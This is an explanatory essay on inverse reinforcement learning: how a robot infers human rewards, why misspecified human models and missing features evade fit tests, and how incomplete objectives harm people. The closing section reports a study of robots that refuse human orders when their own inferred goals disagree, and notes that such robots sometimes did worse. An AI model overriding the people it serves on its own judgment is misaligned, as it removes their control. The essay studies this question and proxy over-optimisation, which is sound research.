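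The test used demonstrations that other researchers had collected from 60 people online. Participants crossed a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points per step, which makes eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own route. The other group also earned the points scored by a learner who would see their demonstration. This second group more often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles.

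As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 percent of the literal group, while the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 percent of the people who were teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that 70 percent mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten points, to 90 percent, and the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the gap, so people must also have differed from the pedagogic model in other ways.

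Exaggeration may therefore matter less for inferring the reward than for testing the objective class. Milli and Dragan didn't estimate β, but a literal robot could plausibly find the right θ and still report that θ explains the person's behavior poorly.

Trying to fix this by choosing the human model that predicts behaviour best can make the inferred rewards less accurate, as Milli and Dragan show. In their example, there are two possible rewards and nine observations, and one model gives the observations four times the probability that the other does. Yet when the models infer the reward behind each observation, the better predictor gives the correct answers a joint probability of 0.125, while the worse one gives them 0.148. (The paper's printed formula for the second figure comes to 0.099, which would reverse the result, but its data give 0.148.) Both models start by treating the two rewards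 as equally common, although one reward produced six of the nine observations. The worse predictor infers the rewards better because its own error happens to offset this one.

### Which mistakes about people can IRL tolerate?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal criterion. Let f be the robot's model of how a reward leads to behaviour, and let g be the way the person actually behaves. The robot observes g(R) for the true reward R and settles on some reward that would produce the same behaviour under f. The model f is robust to g if f and g differ and three conditions hold:

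- Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
- Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
- Every behaviour that g can produce is one that f can also produce.

"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate apply both standards to the three usual models: the noisily rational model, applied to single actions instead of whole paths; perfect optimality; and maximum causal entropy, which assumes that people trade reward off against keeping their actions random.

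| Robot's model | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies must be right | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Perfectly optimal | None | None |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

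The result for β seems to conflict with the evidence that assuming too high a β can ruin the inference. The explanation is that a robot can make up for a wrong β by rescaling θ, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but the robot used by Bobu and colleagues can't, because its θ has a fixed length. The mismatch shows up in β instead.

The third condition excludes the cases in which a fit test would raise an alarm, where the robot sees behaviour that its model can't produce. If the class contained every possible reward, there would be almost no such cases, because, as Skalse and Abate note, any policy that gives every action some probability is noisily rational for some reward. A robot with an unrestricted class would therefore fit the behaviour of clumsy, biased and pedagogic people perfectly, and mistake their quirks for preferences.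 A smaller class is more likely to produce a false alarm, but the engineer at least learns from it that something is wrong.

All three models require the correct discount (how much less a reward counts for each step of delay) and correct beliefs about how actions change the world. For example, let Φ be any function of position, and suppose the robot adds γΦ(next position) − Φ(current position) to the reward at each step, where γ is the discount. These additions cancel along every path except for the starting value, which is the same for all paths, so behaviour can't reveal whether they are there. But if the robot assumes γ = 0.99 and the person's true discount is 0.98, 0.01 × Φ(next position) is left over at each step. A step to a position where Φ is 1,000 then gets a spurious reward of 10.

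Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure such errors on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically. They can't guarantee an error below 0.5, about the distance between two unrelated rewards, if there is even a tiny mistake about the discount or the world's dynamics. They also prove that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, tiny errors about behaviour can lead to huge errors about the reward. For example, two people with opposite but very faint preferences act almost alike. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that the results about discounts and dynamics should apply to most models of behaviour.

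These are worst cases over very large sets of rewards. The discount example doesn't carry over directly to the cup robot, because the robot's three features can't represent an arbitrary Φ. Skalse and Abate agree that a restricted class might avoid some of their negative results, but only if it contains the true reward, which is what a test of the class is meant to establish.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct a bad case, in which a person differs from the robot's model only at the exact actions in the data, and this small difference produces a very large error in θ. But they consider it contrived, and prove that under a further assumption

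expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

The divergence measures how differently the two choose actions in the situations the person encounters. The assumption is that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least an amount set by c as θ changes. Roughly, once a change in θ has made an action less attractive, further change in the same direction can't make it attractive again. Hong and colleagues admit that some simple navigation problems violate this assumption.

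Their experiments used grids and a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. When simulated players were short-sighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the reward. They also collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot's estimate of the pad's position improved as the researchers shifted its model of the player from a near-perfect pilot towards an imitation of these people.

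Skalse and Abate object that the distance between two sets of reward parameters is a poor measure of how differently they rank behaviour, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when their assumption holds. The first objection is weaker for a robot with three well-understood weights of fixed length than for one with a neural network. Hong and colleagues' experiments are encouraging, but the landing game had only one unknown number. Their bound is an upper limit on the error. A better human model lowers that limit, but the actual error can still rise beneath it, so the bound doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan's example.

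Both sides assume that the true reward is in the class, so neither result shows how often an error in the human model would trigger a false alarm. The 2026 paper on transferable rewards comes a little closer. It assumes that the person acts on a slightly wrong reward that is also in the class, and shows that the robot's reward works about as well in new environments as the person does. Under that assumption, the person's mistakes would cause no misfit because the class contains an objective that matches them.

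### Telling the causes apart

The demonstrations alone may not reveal why they fit poorly, so an engineer has to change something about the situation and see whether the misfit changes too. Practice should raise β if the person is clumsy, but it shouldn't weaken a wish to keep a shirt clean. Bobu and colleagues let every participant practise before recording, so we can't tell from their data how much difference practice makes. Early attempts can also be poor evidence about the objective. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves that if we know only that a learner's average performance approaches the best possible, we can generally infer their preferred action in each situation but not how they value the other actions.

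Repeated demonstrations by one person can separate random scatter from a steady offset. Suppose five paths pass 12 centimetres higher on average than the best path in the class, with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. The average is then uncertain by only about 0.9 centimetres, so random clumsiness is a poor explanation. It would be a good explanation if the average offset were 1 centimetre and the standard deviation 12. Merker and colleagues have tested a related idea, using variation between demonstrations to find features that people weren't attending to, but not to find missing features.

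A steady offset could still come from bias or limited reach, and repeated demonstrations won't necessarily reveal what else the person could have done. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if someone with a β of 5 can either tilt a mug or turn it over, the chance of seeing the worse option even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 percent.

An easier input device should raise β if the difficulty is physical. The participants in the studies by Bobu and colleagues all moved the arm by hand, and those in the shared-autonomy study by Zurek and colleagues all used a keyboard, so these studies don't show how β changes when the same person switches devices. The easiest input is a choice between two recorded paths. The robot could show the person their own demonstration next to the best path available under its objective class. The person should prefer the robot's path if they were merely clumsy,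 and their own if they were worried about something the class leaves out, such as their shirt.

It also helps to look at where the errors occur. If a detour always happens at the same joint angle, the arm may be stiff there. If the detour moves when the person's chair moves, the cause is probably something about the person, which could be either their reach or their shirt. Switching to a joystick would rule out reach.

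Benac and colleagues have a more formal way to locate a misfit. They fit one reward to all the records and freeze it. Then, for each record, they find the smallest adjustments to that reward, tied to particular regions of the data, that make the remaining decisions look nearly optimal. They tested this on simulated navigation, a cancer treatment simulator and intensive-care data, and report that the adjustments grew with the amount of relevant information they withheld. The method assumes that the experts acted well, so it would also treat a clumsy person's slips as missing information.

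Engineers can also fit several human models to the same data and check whether any of them removes the misfit. Milli and Dragan tried this with a mixture of their two models. For people who were teaching, the mixture fitted much better than either model alone, but it didn't improve the pedagogic robot's inferences. A flexible enough human model can fit any demonstration, for example by assuming the person had no other option. Hong and colleagues report that earlier researchers tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations across similar tasks and found this difficult without prior knowledge.

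The best safeguard is probably to estimate a person's β on tasks where their objective is already known. Bobu and colleagues did something like this for corrections when they calibrated β̂ with pushes from people they had told what to correct. The same could work for an individual's demonstrations. If someone has a β of 30 when asked to keep the cup near the table and 0.3 when carrying it however they like, clumsiness is unlikely to explain the difference. But the calibration task has to demand about as much precision as the real one. Avoiding the laptop would be a poor choice because it leaves so much room for error that even a clumsy person would get a high β.

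## Why does a good fit not prove the class adequate?

A class can pass the test even though it lacks something the person cares about. This missed detection can be worse than a false alarm, which wastes some of an engineer's time, because nothing prompts anyone to look further. It can happen because a known feature varied with the missing one in every demonstration, or because the class is so flexible that it would have fitted almost any behaviour.

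### Two concerns, one path

Suppose a person always keeps the cup away from their shirt. The robot has no feature for the person's body, and the only objective in its class is to avoid the laptop. In the first room, the laptop is on the left with the person sitting behind it, so the cup can go left, past both of them, or right, past neither. In the second room, the laptop is still on the left, but the person sits on the right.

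| Path | Laptop penalty | Body penalty (unknown to the robot) |
|---|---|---|
| First room, left | 1 | 1 |
| First room, right | 0 | 0 |
| Second room, left | 1 | 0 |
| Second room, right | 0 | 1 |

The person goes right in the first room. At β = 2, the laptop objective gives this path a probability of 0.88, compared with 0.5 for a random choice. If β = 0 and β = 2 start out equally likely, five such demonstrations make β = 2 about 17 times as probable as β = 0, so the robot doesn't raise the flag. In the second room the person goes left, and the same objective gives that path a probability of only 0.12.

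More data from the first room wouldn't help. Suppose that for every path available there, the missing feature m(x) equals aΦ(x) + c, where Φ is the laptop penalty, a is positive and c is a constant. A person who puts a positive weight w on m(x) then has a cost of waΦ(x) + wc. The term wc is the same for every path, so it cancels out of the noisily rational formula. With a suitable β, the laptop objective therefore predicts the person's choices in that room, including mistakes, exactly as well as the true objective does.

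A looser match than this can also mislead the robot. The two concerns only need to favour the same path, as they did for some of the 12 people in the study by Bobu and colleagues who were protecting their clothes.

Earlier demonstrations also make the robot slower to detect the poor fit once the rooms differ. After five demonstrations in the first room, the robot needs two from the second before β = 0 becomes more probable than β = 2; after 50, it needs 20. At that point, a robot with a finer list of β values would settle on about 0.9 and treat the person as someone who tries to avoid laptops but is somewhat careless about it. An engineer should therefore check how well the same θ fits in each room, not only in the pooled data.

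### Why larger classes are harder to reject

An engineer who worries about missing features will naturally add some. The new class still contains every objective in the old one, with zero weight on the added features, so the smallest achievable misfit can't rise. It falls if the person cares about an added feature, but it can also fall by luck, as it did in the coaster example when a third cost made the cup's position optimal.

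In a simple case, we can calculate the chance that a class fits a person's choices by luck. The person chooses between two paths on n occasions, and the class contains every weighted sum of d features, with a weight vector θ whose entries can have either sign. The class explains the choices if a single θ gives the chosen path the lower cost every time. Suppose the person chooses by tossing a coin. If the feature differences between the paired paths are in general position, a standard counting formula gives the chance that some θ explains all n choices as the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n − 1, i) for i from 0 to d − 1, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹.

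| Number of choices | 3 features | 10 features | 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.04% | 50% | 100% |
| 40 | Under 0.001% | 0.05% | 50% |

Twenty two-way choices are a hard test for a class with three features, but a class with twenty features can fit them whatever the person chooses. A full demonstration is a harder test than a single two-way choice because the person's path is compared with every alternative on the robot's list, but extra features still make it easier to pass.

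Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with an expressive class may mistake a missing feature for slight noise in what the person does. They propose collecting much more input, and more varied input, because eventually no single hypothesis will explain all of it, even if each piece might fit some hypothesis. The table supports this as long as the number of features stays well below the number of choices. It also suggests that anyone who enlarges a class should collect more demonstrations before trusting a good fit.

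A larger class is still more likely to contain what the person wants, so this is not a reason to keep the class small. If an engineer leaves out the body feature to make the test more sensitive, the robot will fail the test.

### Rewards that make anything optimal

If a class has no restrictions, the test has no power at all. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls the underlying problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards makes the observed behaviour optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the exact condition from that paper. Let R be a list of the rewards for being in each state, let P_a hold the probabilities of moving between states under action a, and let P_π hold the same probabilities under the person's own behaviour. With a discount of γ, the behaviour is optimal exactly when, for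 every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state if they continue their current behaviour. The condition means that trying a different action for one step never leads, on average, to a more valuable state. A constant R makes the left side zero, so any behaviour satisfies the condition.

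An engineer can ban constant rewards, but a worse problem remains if rewards may depend on actions as well as states. The class then includes a reward that gives 1 point for whatever the person did in each state and 0 for anything else. This reward isn't constant, and it makes their behaviour the only optimal behaviour, with a suboptimality gap of zero. If they had done the opposite, another reward in the class would have fit just as well. A perfect fit is therefore guaranteed, before any demonstration, for anyone who always takes the same action in a given state.

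To choose among the many rewards that fit the demonstrations, Ng and Russell proposed heuristics that favour the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives most clearly. All the candidates already fitted, so the choice is not evidence that any of them is right. Lazzati and colleagues point out that infinitely many rewards remain feasible however many demonstrations the person gives.

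### Separating goals from irrationality

The ambiguity becomes worse if the robot also has to work out how the person makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. Even if the robot knows what the person would do in every state, any reward is compatible with that behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces it whatever the reward is. Someone who swings the cup clear of their shirt may want a clean shirt and plan well, or want a stained shirt and plan so badly that they always do the opposite.

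We can't rule out the second explanation, with its opposite reward, by calling it too complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both the planner and the reward. Turning the first explanation into the second only takes a minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner, so the two programs have nearly the same length.

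Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the simplest explanations are among the useless ones. A short program can build from the person's behaviour either a planner that ignores rewards or a reward function that gives a high value to whatever the person did. A realistic explanation has to contain much more, such as how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This argument is less secure than their result about opposites, because they offer the greater complexity of realistic explanations as a conjecture with qualitative support. Both assume a reasonable programming language, since the length of a program depends on the language.

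The β test contains the same symmetry. Only the product of β and θ affects its predictions, so a person with θ = (0, 0, 1) and β = −2 behaves exactly like one with θ = (0, 0, −1) and β = 2. The robot avoids this ambiguity only because its engineers don't allow β to be negative, which assumes that people get what they want more often than they would by chance. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption, because observations of behaviour can't establish it.

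The assumption is modest, and few people would dispute it for someone carrying coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result "is no reason for despair". They hope that a few minimal assumptions about planners and rewards will let a robot infer the rest from enough data. They also note that people routinely judge what others want and often agree, which implies that people already share such assumptions.

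Other evidence can help. Lazzati and colleagues list proposals to use several environments, several experts or other kinds of human feedback. For example, a person might tell the robot that a detour was a slip, but the robot then has to assume that people report their own mistakes accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. Still, a household robot doesn't need a complete theory of human irrationality. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning preferences from behaviour with no assumptions, but it doesn't show that sensible assumptions about carrying cups will fail.

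### Predicting demonstrations the robot hasn't seen

An engineer can make the test harder to pass by fitting θ and β to some of the demonstrations, freezing them, and checking how well they predict the rest. This exposes a reward that only memorises what the person did, because such a reward gives no basis for predicting behaviour in states that the fitted demonstrations didn't reach. It can't rule out the explanation that the person wants a stained shirt and always fails to get one, because that explanation makes the same predictions as the sensible one in every room.

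The test result depends heavily on which demonstrations the engineer holds back. If the engineer holds back a random half of the demonstrations from the first room, the laptop objective gives each of them a probability of 0.88, and the class passes. Holding back the demonstrations from the second room instead lowers the probability to 0.12, which is worse than a coin toss. Held-out demonstrations should therefore come from different rooms, starting positions and tasks, so that they don't repeat the coincidences in the first set.

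A poor prediction in a new room doesn't prove that the class is inadequate. The class may contain the right objective, and the robot may have chosen the wrong weights because the first room contained too little information about them. To find out, the engineer can fit a single θ to all the rooms together. If it fits them all, the first estimate was wrong. If no θ does, the class is probably missing something. In the two-room example, a positive laptop weight fits the first room, and a negative weight would fit the second if the class allowed it. With equal numbers of demonstrations from each room, no weight does better than chance on both together.

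In a 2017 paper on repeated IRL, Amin, Jiang and Singh studied a learner that acts for a person in one task after another. Whenever it surprises the person by doing worse than they would have done, they demonstrate what they wanted, and the learner tries to keep the number of surprises low. Counting surprises could also test the class. If the person never makes mistakes and no objective has two equally good best paths, every surprise rules out at least the objective the robot was using. With the 19 objectives that Bobu and colleagues used for demonstrations, a robot could then surprise the person at most 18 times if one of the 19 were correct, so a nineteenth surprise would prove that none was. Real people do make mistakes, so a practical test would have to allow for some extra surprises, but surprises that keep coming at the same rate would suggest that the class is inadequate.

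### Choosing rooms that pull the features apart

An engineer can build a revealing room instead of waiting for one to turn up. Amin and Singh point out that some of the ambiguity in IRL is harmless because it concerns only a reward's units and zero point. The rest comes from what they call experimental unidentifiability, in which two rewards imply the same behavior in the environments seen so far but different behavior in others.

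In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller reward, and the agent passes through y whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. The agent's behavior in this maze fits both explanations, but moving the walls can distinguish them. One new layout reveals that y is rewarding. In another, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. With a discount factor of 0.8 per step, this choice implies that the reward at y is at least 0.8⁷ times the reward at x, or about a fifth as large.

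Amin and Singh prove that if the experimenter can create any environment, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. Their method first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose which state in each pair to stay in, which eliminates half the candidates for the best state in every round. It finds the worst state in the same way. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. With 100 states and an error of 0.01, each of the three searches takes about seven rounds, so roughly 21 environments are enough.

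Nobody can rearrange a kitchen that freely, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only place walls in a 10 by 10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Before each round, their greedy method looked for the maze that would rule out the most candidate rewards if the agent gave its least informative response. They measured the largest error on any square, averaged over 20 simulations.

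| Mazes observed | How the experimenter chose them | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best result from any single maze tried | Above 5 |
| 25 | At random | 0.97 (better of two random methods) |
| 25 | Greedy method | 0.27 |

An error of 0.97 is almost as large as one of the smaller rewards, so a learner using random mazes could still fail almost entirely to detect one of them. The greedy method reached about the same accuracy after 16 mazes.

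Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally and that its reward depends only on the states the learner knows about. If the reward depends on something else, the set of rewards that fit the observations can shrink to constant rewards, but it never becomes empty, because a constant reward fits every observation. In the two-room example, a perfectly optimal person's choices require a laptop weight of at least zero in the first room and at most zero in the second, which leaves only zero. An engineer could take this result as a sign that the class is inadequate, but, as with the feasible reward set, a single mistake by the person can have the same effect.

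The greedy method can also overlook missing features, because it picks environments that separate the candidates in the class. Moving a person's chair, for example, wouldn't help it determine whether that person cares more about the laptop or the table. The engineer therefore also has to vary things the robot doesn't measure, including things nobody suspects are important.

Ordinary variation between rooms may not be enough to distinguish avoiding the laptop from avoiding the person. If both objectives required the same path in half of all rooms, independently from room to room, the chance of finding no disagreement in five rooms would be only 3 percent. But people tend to sit in front of their laptops. If the paths coincide in 90 percent of rooms, the chance rises to 59 percent, and it takes 29 rooms to bring it below 5 percent. Moving the chair once so that the paths differ would also distinguish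 the two objectives, but the tester has to think of doing so.

### Penalising complexity

A complexity penalty adds a term for every extra feature, or for large weights, to the misfit that the robot minimises. A new feature then has to reduce the misfit by more than it increases the penalty. This makes the robot less likely to explain every small variation in the demonstrations with a new preference, but it can't reveal a feature that isn't in the class.

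A penalty on complexity can also choose wrongly between features that are in the class. Suppose the robot has both a laptop feature and a body feature but has seen demonstrations only in the first room. Either feature explains those demonstrations by itself, so a penalty on the number of features makes the robot drop one of them for reasons unrelated to the person. A penalty on the size of the weights also makes an unrelated choice, because it depends on the units. If the engineer records the laptop feature in units that make its values ten times larger, it needs only a tenth of the weight, and the robot will prefer it to the body feature.

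The strength of the penalty also needs care. Amin and Singh subtracted λ times the size of the rewards from their measure of fit. When λ was near 1, the best solution was a reward of zero everywhere. They used 0.5 and got similar results with much smaller values. A sensible penalty helps decide whether a feature improves the fit enough to keep, but finding out whether the person cares about the laptop or merely sits near it requires observing them in a new room.

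### Neural and vision-language reward models

A neural reward model computes a score from camera images or other sensor readings instead of a short list of features. A vision-language model, trained on images and text, can score a video of the robot against a written instruction. When engineers train a large network on a few dozen demonstrations, a good fit to them is very weak evidence that the class is adequate, for the same reason that a class with 20 features can fit any 20 choices. The evidence has to come from scenes and tasks not used in training.

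Like an objective built on the cup robot's three features, a network of any size must give identical scores to movements that produce identical inputs. A single still image doesn't show how fast the cup is moving, and a camera behind the arm may not show the gap between the cup and the person's chest. Engineers can test for this limit by showing people pairs of movements that produce identical inputs. If people consistently prefer one of each pair, more training on the same inputs can't help, and the robot needs a better view or another sensor.

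A pretrained model used without further training is easier to test, since its weights are not adjusted to the demonstrations. But the engineer still has to write the instruction, and trying many wordings is a form of fitting. Suppose 100 wordings each agree with a person's two-way choices half the time, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them matches all of five choices is 96 percent. For 20 choices, it is about 0.01 percent. The engineer should therefore choose the wording using one set of scenes and test it on another.

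Average accuracy on new scenes can hide the failure that matters most. If people sit behind their laptops in 90 percent of the test scenes, a model that has learned only to avoid laptops will match the choices of someone protecting their shirt 90 percent of the time. It will be wrong in every scene where avoiding the laptop conflicts with protecting the shirt. Testing it in a hundred unfamiliar kitchens won't reveal this if people sit behind their laptops in all of them.

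Matched scenes are more informative. An engineer can film the same kitchen twice, moving only the chair, and ask the person which path they prefer each time. If their answer changes and the model's ranking doesn't, the model isn't using the person's position properly, even though it is visible in the footage. The engineer can then train the model on some of these pairs and test it on others in new kitchens. If its predictions improve, the network was able to represent the concern, but the original training data lacked the examples it needed to learn it.

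## How does an inadequate class change the robot's plans?

A wrong objective causes harm only when the robot plans with it. Once the learner has attributed unexplained behaviour to the features in its objective class, the planner searches for the movement that scores best on those features, even when they are irrelevant to what the person wanted.

In the first room of the laptop example, avoiding the laptop also protected the person's shirt, so a robot that learns there puts a large weight on the laptop. In the second room, the person sits on the opposite side from the laptop, and the robot carries the cup past the person every time. An untrained robot that picked a side at random would do this only half the time, so the demonstrations made the robot worse at protecting the shirt, which is what the person cared about. Planning also makes the mistake more consistent, because the planner always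 takes the best path under the learned objective, whereas the robot's model of people allows them to stray from it sometimes.

### When copying the person is good enough

The damage is limited if the robot stays in the same environment and closely reproduces what the person did. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that watches an expert, such as a driver, in order to perform as well as the expert does. Each state s has a list of features φ(s) with values between 0 and 1. The reward in that state is w · φ(s), and the absolute values of the weights w sum to at most one. The expected feature totals of a policy π, with later steps discounted by γ, are

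μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Because the reward is linear, a policy's expected total reward is w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature totals therefore earn the same reward, so the learner can match the expert's reward by matching its feature totals, without knowing w. If the totals differ by a distance d, the rewards differ by at most d. The algorithm finds the weights under which the expert out-earns every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the margin is small.

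Suppose the class lacks something and the true reward is w · φ(s) + ε(s), where the residual ε(s) is the part that the features leave out. Let ‖ε‖∞ be the largest size of the residual in any state. If the robot matches the person's feature totals exactly, the terms with w cancel, and the robot's loss compared with the person is

E[Σ γᵗε(sₜ)] for the person − E[Σ γᵗε(sₜ)] for the robot

No residual is larger than ‖ε‖∞, and the discounts 1 + γ + γ² + … sum to 1/(1 − γ). Each of the two expectations therefore lies between −‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ) and ‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ), which gives

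loss ≤ 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

With ‖ε‖∞ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 2. If the reward in each state is between −1 and 1, total rewards run from −10 to 10, so the bound is a tenth of the range. Abbeel and Ng state only that the loss grows at most in proportion to ‖ε‖∞, and the factor 2/(1 − γ) comes from the cancellation.

The loss can reach this limit. Suppose the person always holds the cup where the residual is 0.1, and the robot always holds it where the residual is −0.1, at the same distances from the laptop and the table. The loss is then exactly 2. The bound is still reassuring when the class is nearly adequate, because it holds for every permitted w. The engineer can therefore apply it to the weights that leave the smallest residual, even without knowing them.

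### Why the bound doesn't cover a new room

The guarantee comes from matching feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng note that the algorithm may not recover the expert's reward. In a new room, the robot has no demonstration to match. It plans with its learned weights ŵ, so everything that those weights get wrong now counts as residual:

ε̂(s) = true reward in s − ŵ · φ(s)

By a similar argument, a robot that finds the best policy for ŵ falls short of the best possible behaviour by at most 2‖ε̂‖∞/(1 − γ). But ‖ε̂‖∞ is now the largest error in any state of the new room, and demonstrations from the old room may give no information about it.

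Suppose the true reward is −1 at each step when the cup is beside the person and 0 otherwise, and the robot has learned a reward of −1 beside the laptop and 0 otherwise. In the first room, the two rewards are equal everywhere, so ε̂ and the bound are both zero. In the second room, ε̂ is 1 beside the laptop and −1 beside the person, so with γ = 0.9 the bound rises to 20. A robot that keeps the cup beside the person indefinitely loses 10, the largest possible loss under the true reward.

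When the objective class leaves out a minor concern, the learner shifts the weights on the other concerns to account for it. The shifted weights can cause large errors in a new room if the missing concern no longer coincides with the others as it did in the demonstrations. The omission would do little damage if the other weights were right.

### Optimising an objective that leaves things out

Better learning wouldn't solve the whole problem. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that, under certain conditions, no objective that leaves out some of what a person values is safe for a robot to optimise indefinitely.

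In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so lowering one attribute always makes room to raise another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot's objective includes fewer than L of the attributes and rises with each one it includes. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually gets as close as it can to the highest possible score on its objective.

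The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to improve its score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which optimising an incomplete objective is certain to hurt the person. For every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. Provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, this condition holds if and only if optimising any incomplete objective eventually brings utility down to any level you name. To show that the condition leads to harm, the proof takes the state with the best robot score among those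 with utility of at least u. The robot can still improve that score by sacrificing some of an omitted attribute, so if it keeps improving its score, utility must eventually fall below u.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can sum to at most 100. Suppose the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and the system starts with values of 2, 4, 6 and 6:

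| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Best state for people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The system's score more than doubles from start to end. If the system passes through the best state on the way, utility first rises from 18 to 20 and then falls to 14.14, so the objective would seem to be working if someone checked early.

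Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that this example meets the conditions of their theorem, but its formula doesn't quite meet them. The formula squares diversity, so a diversity of −5 uses as many resources as a diversity of 5. The system therefore gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero, and the loss stops there. Losses can be unlimited only if the system can keep lowering an attribute to free up more resources. A cup robot is closer to the limited case, because a shirt can only get so wet. This makes the theorem a poor guide to how bad the robot's plan will be. It still explains well why a better planner doesn't help, since a stronger optimiser more reliably finds the trade-offs against the missing feature.

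One remedy is to keep the robot from changing anything its objective omits. If the omitted attributes stay fixed and the robot's score measures the person's utility at those fixed values, every increase in the score is a gain for the person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to hold a large, unknown set of attributes constant. Early attempts limit how much the robot changes the world as a whole.

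They also propose that the person step in at regular intervals to give the robot a new objective or switch it off. This guarantees nothing if the robot might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its score, because then the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume an efficient robot, which sacrifices an omitted attribute only as far as its objective benefits. The person should choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity for the objective, where sensitivity is how much utility changes per unit of resources. For the recommendation system, these are revenue and engagement at first, because they are lowest and have the most to gain. As long as the world stays close to its starting state, raising the robot's score also raises utility. The person has to update the objective before the robot goes further, so the robot must not change the world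 faster than people can react.

Combining the remedies gives a stronger result. If the person repeatedly selects the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot holds the other attributes constant, the process converges on the best feasible state, assuming U is concave and C is convex. For the recommendation system, that state has all four values at 5.

In these proofs, the objective can include only a limited number of attributes at once, but the person can swap in any attribute. If the robot has no body feature, the person can only change the weights on effort, table and laptop, however often they step in. Interaction therefore repairs the objective only if it can also add features.

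### When should the robot follow orders?

A person who sees the robot heading for their shirt might tell it to go the other way. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a robot that can refuse. At each step, the person orders an action. The robot estimates the person's weights θ from all the orders so far, then takes the best action under that estimate, even if it differs from the latest order.

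If the robot's model is correct and the person sometimes makes mistakes, refusing some orders can help. Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot, acting on its average belief about θ, does at least as well in expectation as one that follows every order, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. The less rational the person is, the more the robot eventually gains, but the more slowly it learns.

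In simulations, a robot with too few features obeyed less often than it should have, and it sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with unnecessary features obeyed more often than one with the correct set, and it still did better than the robot that always obeyed.

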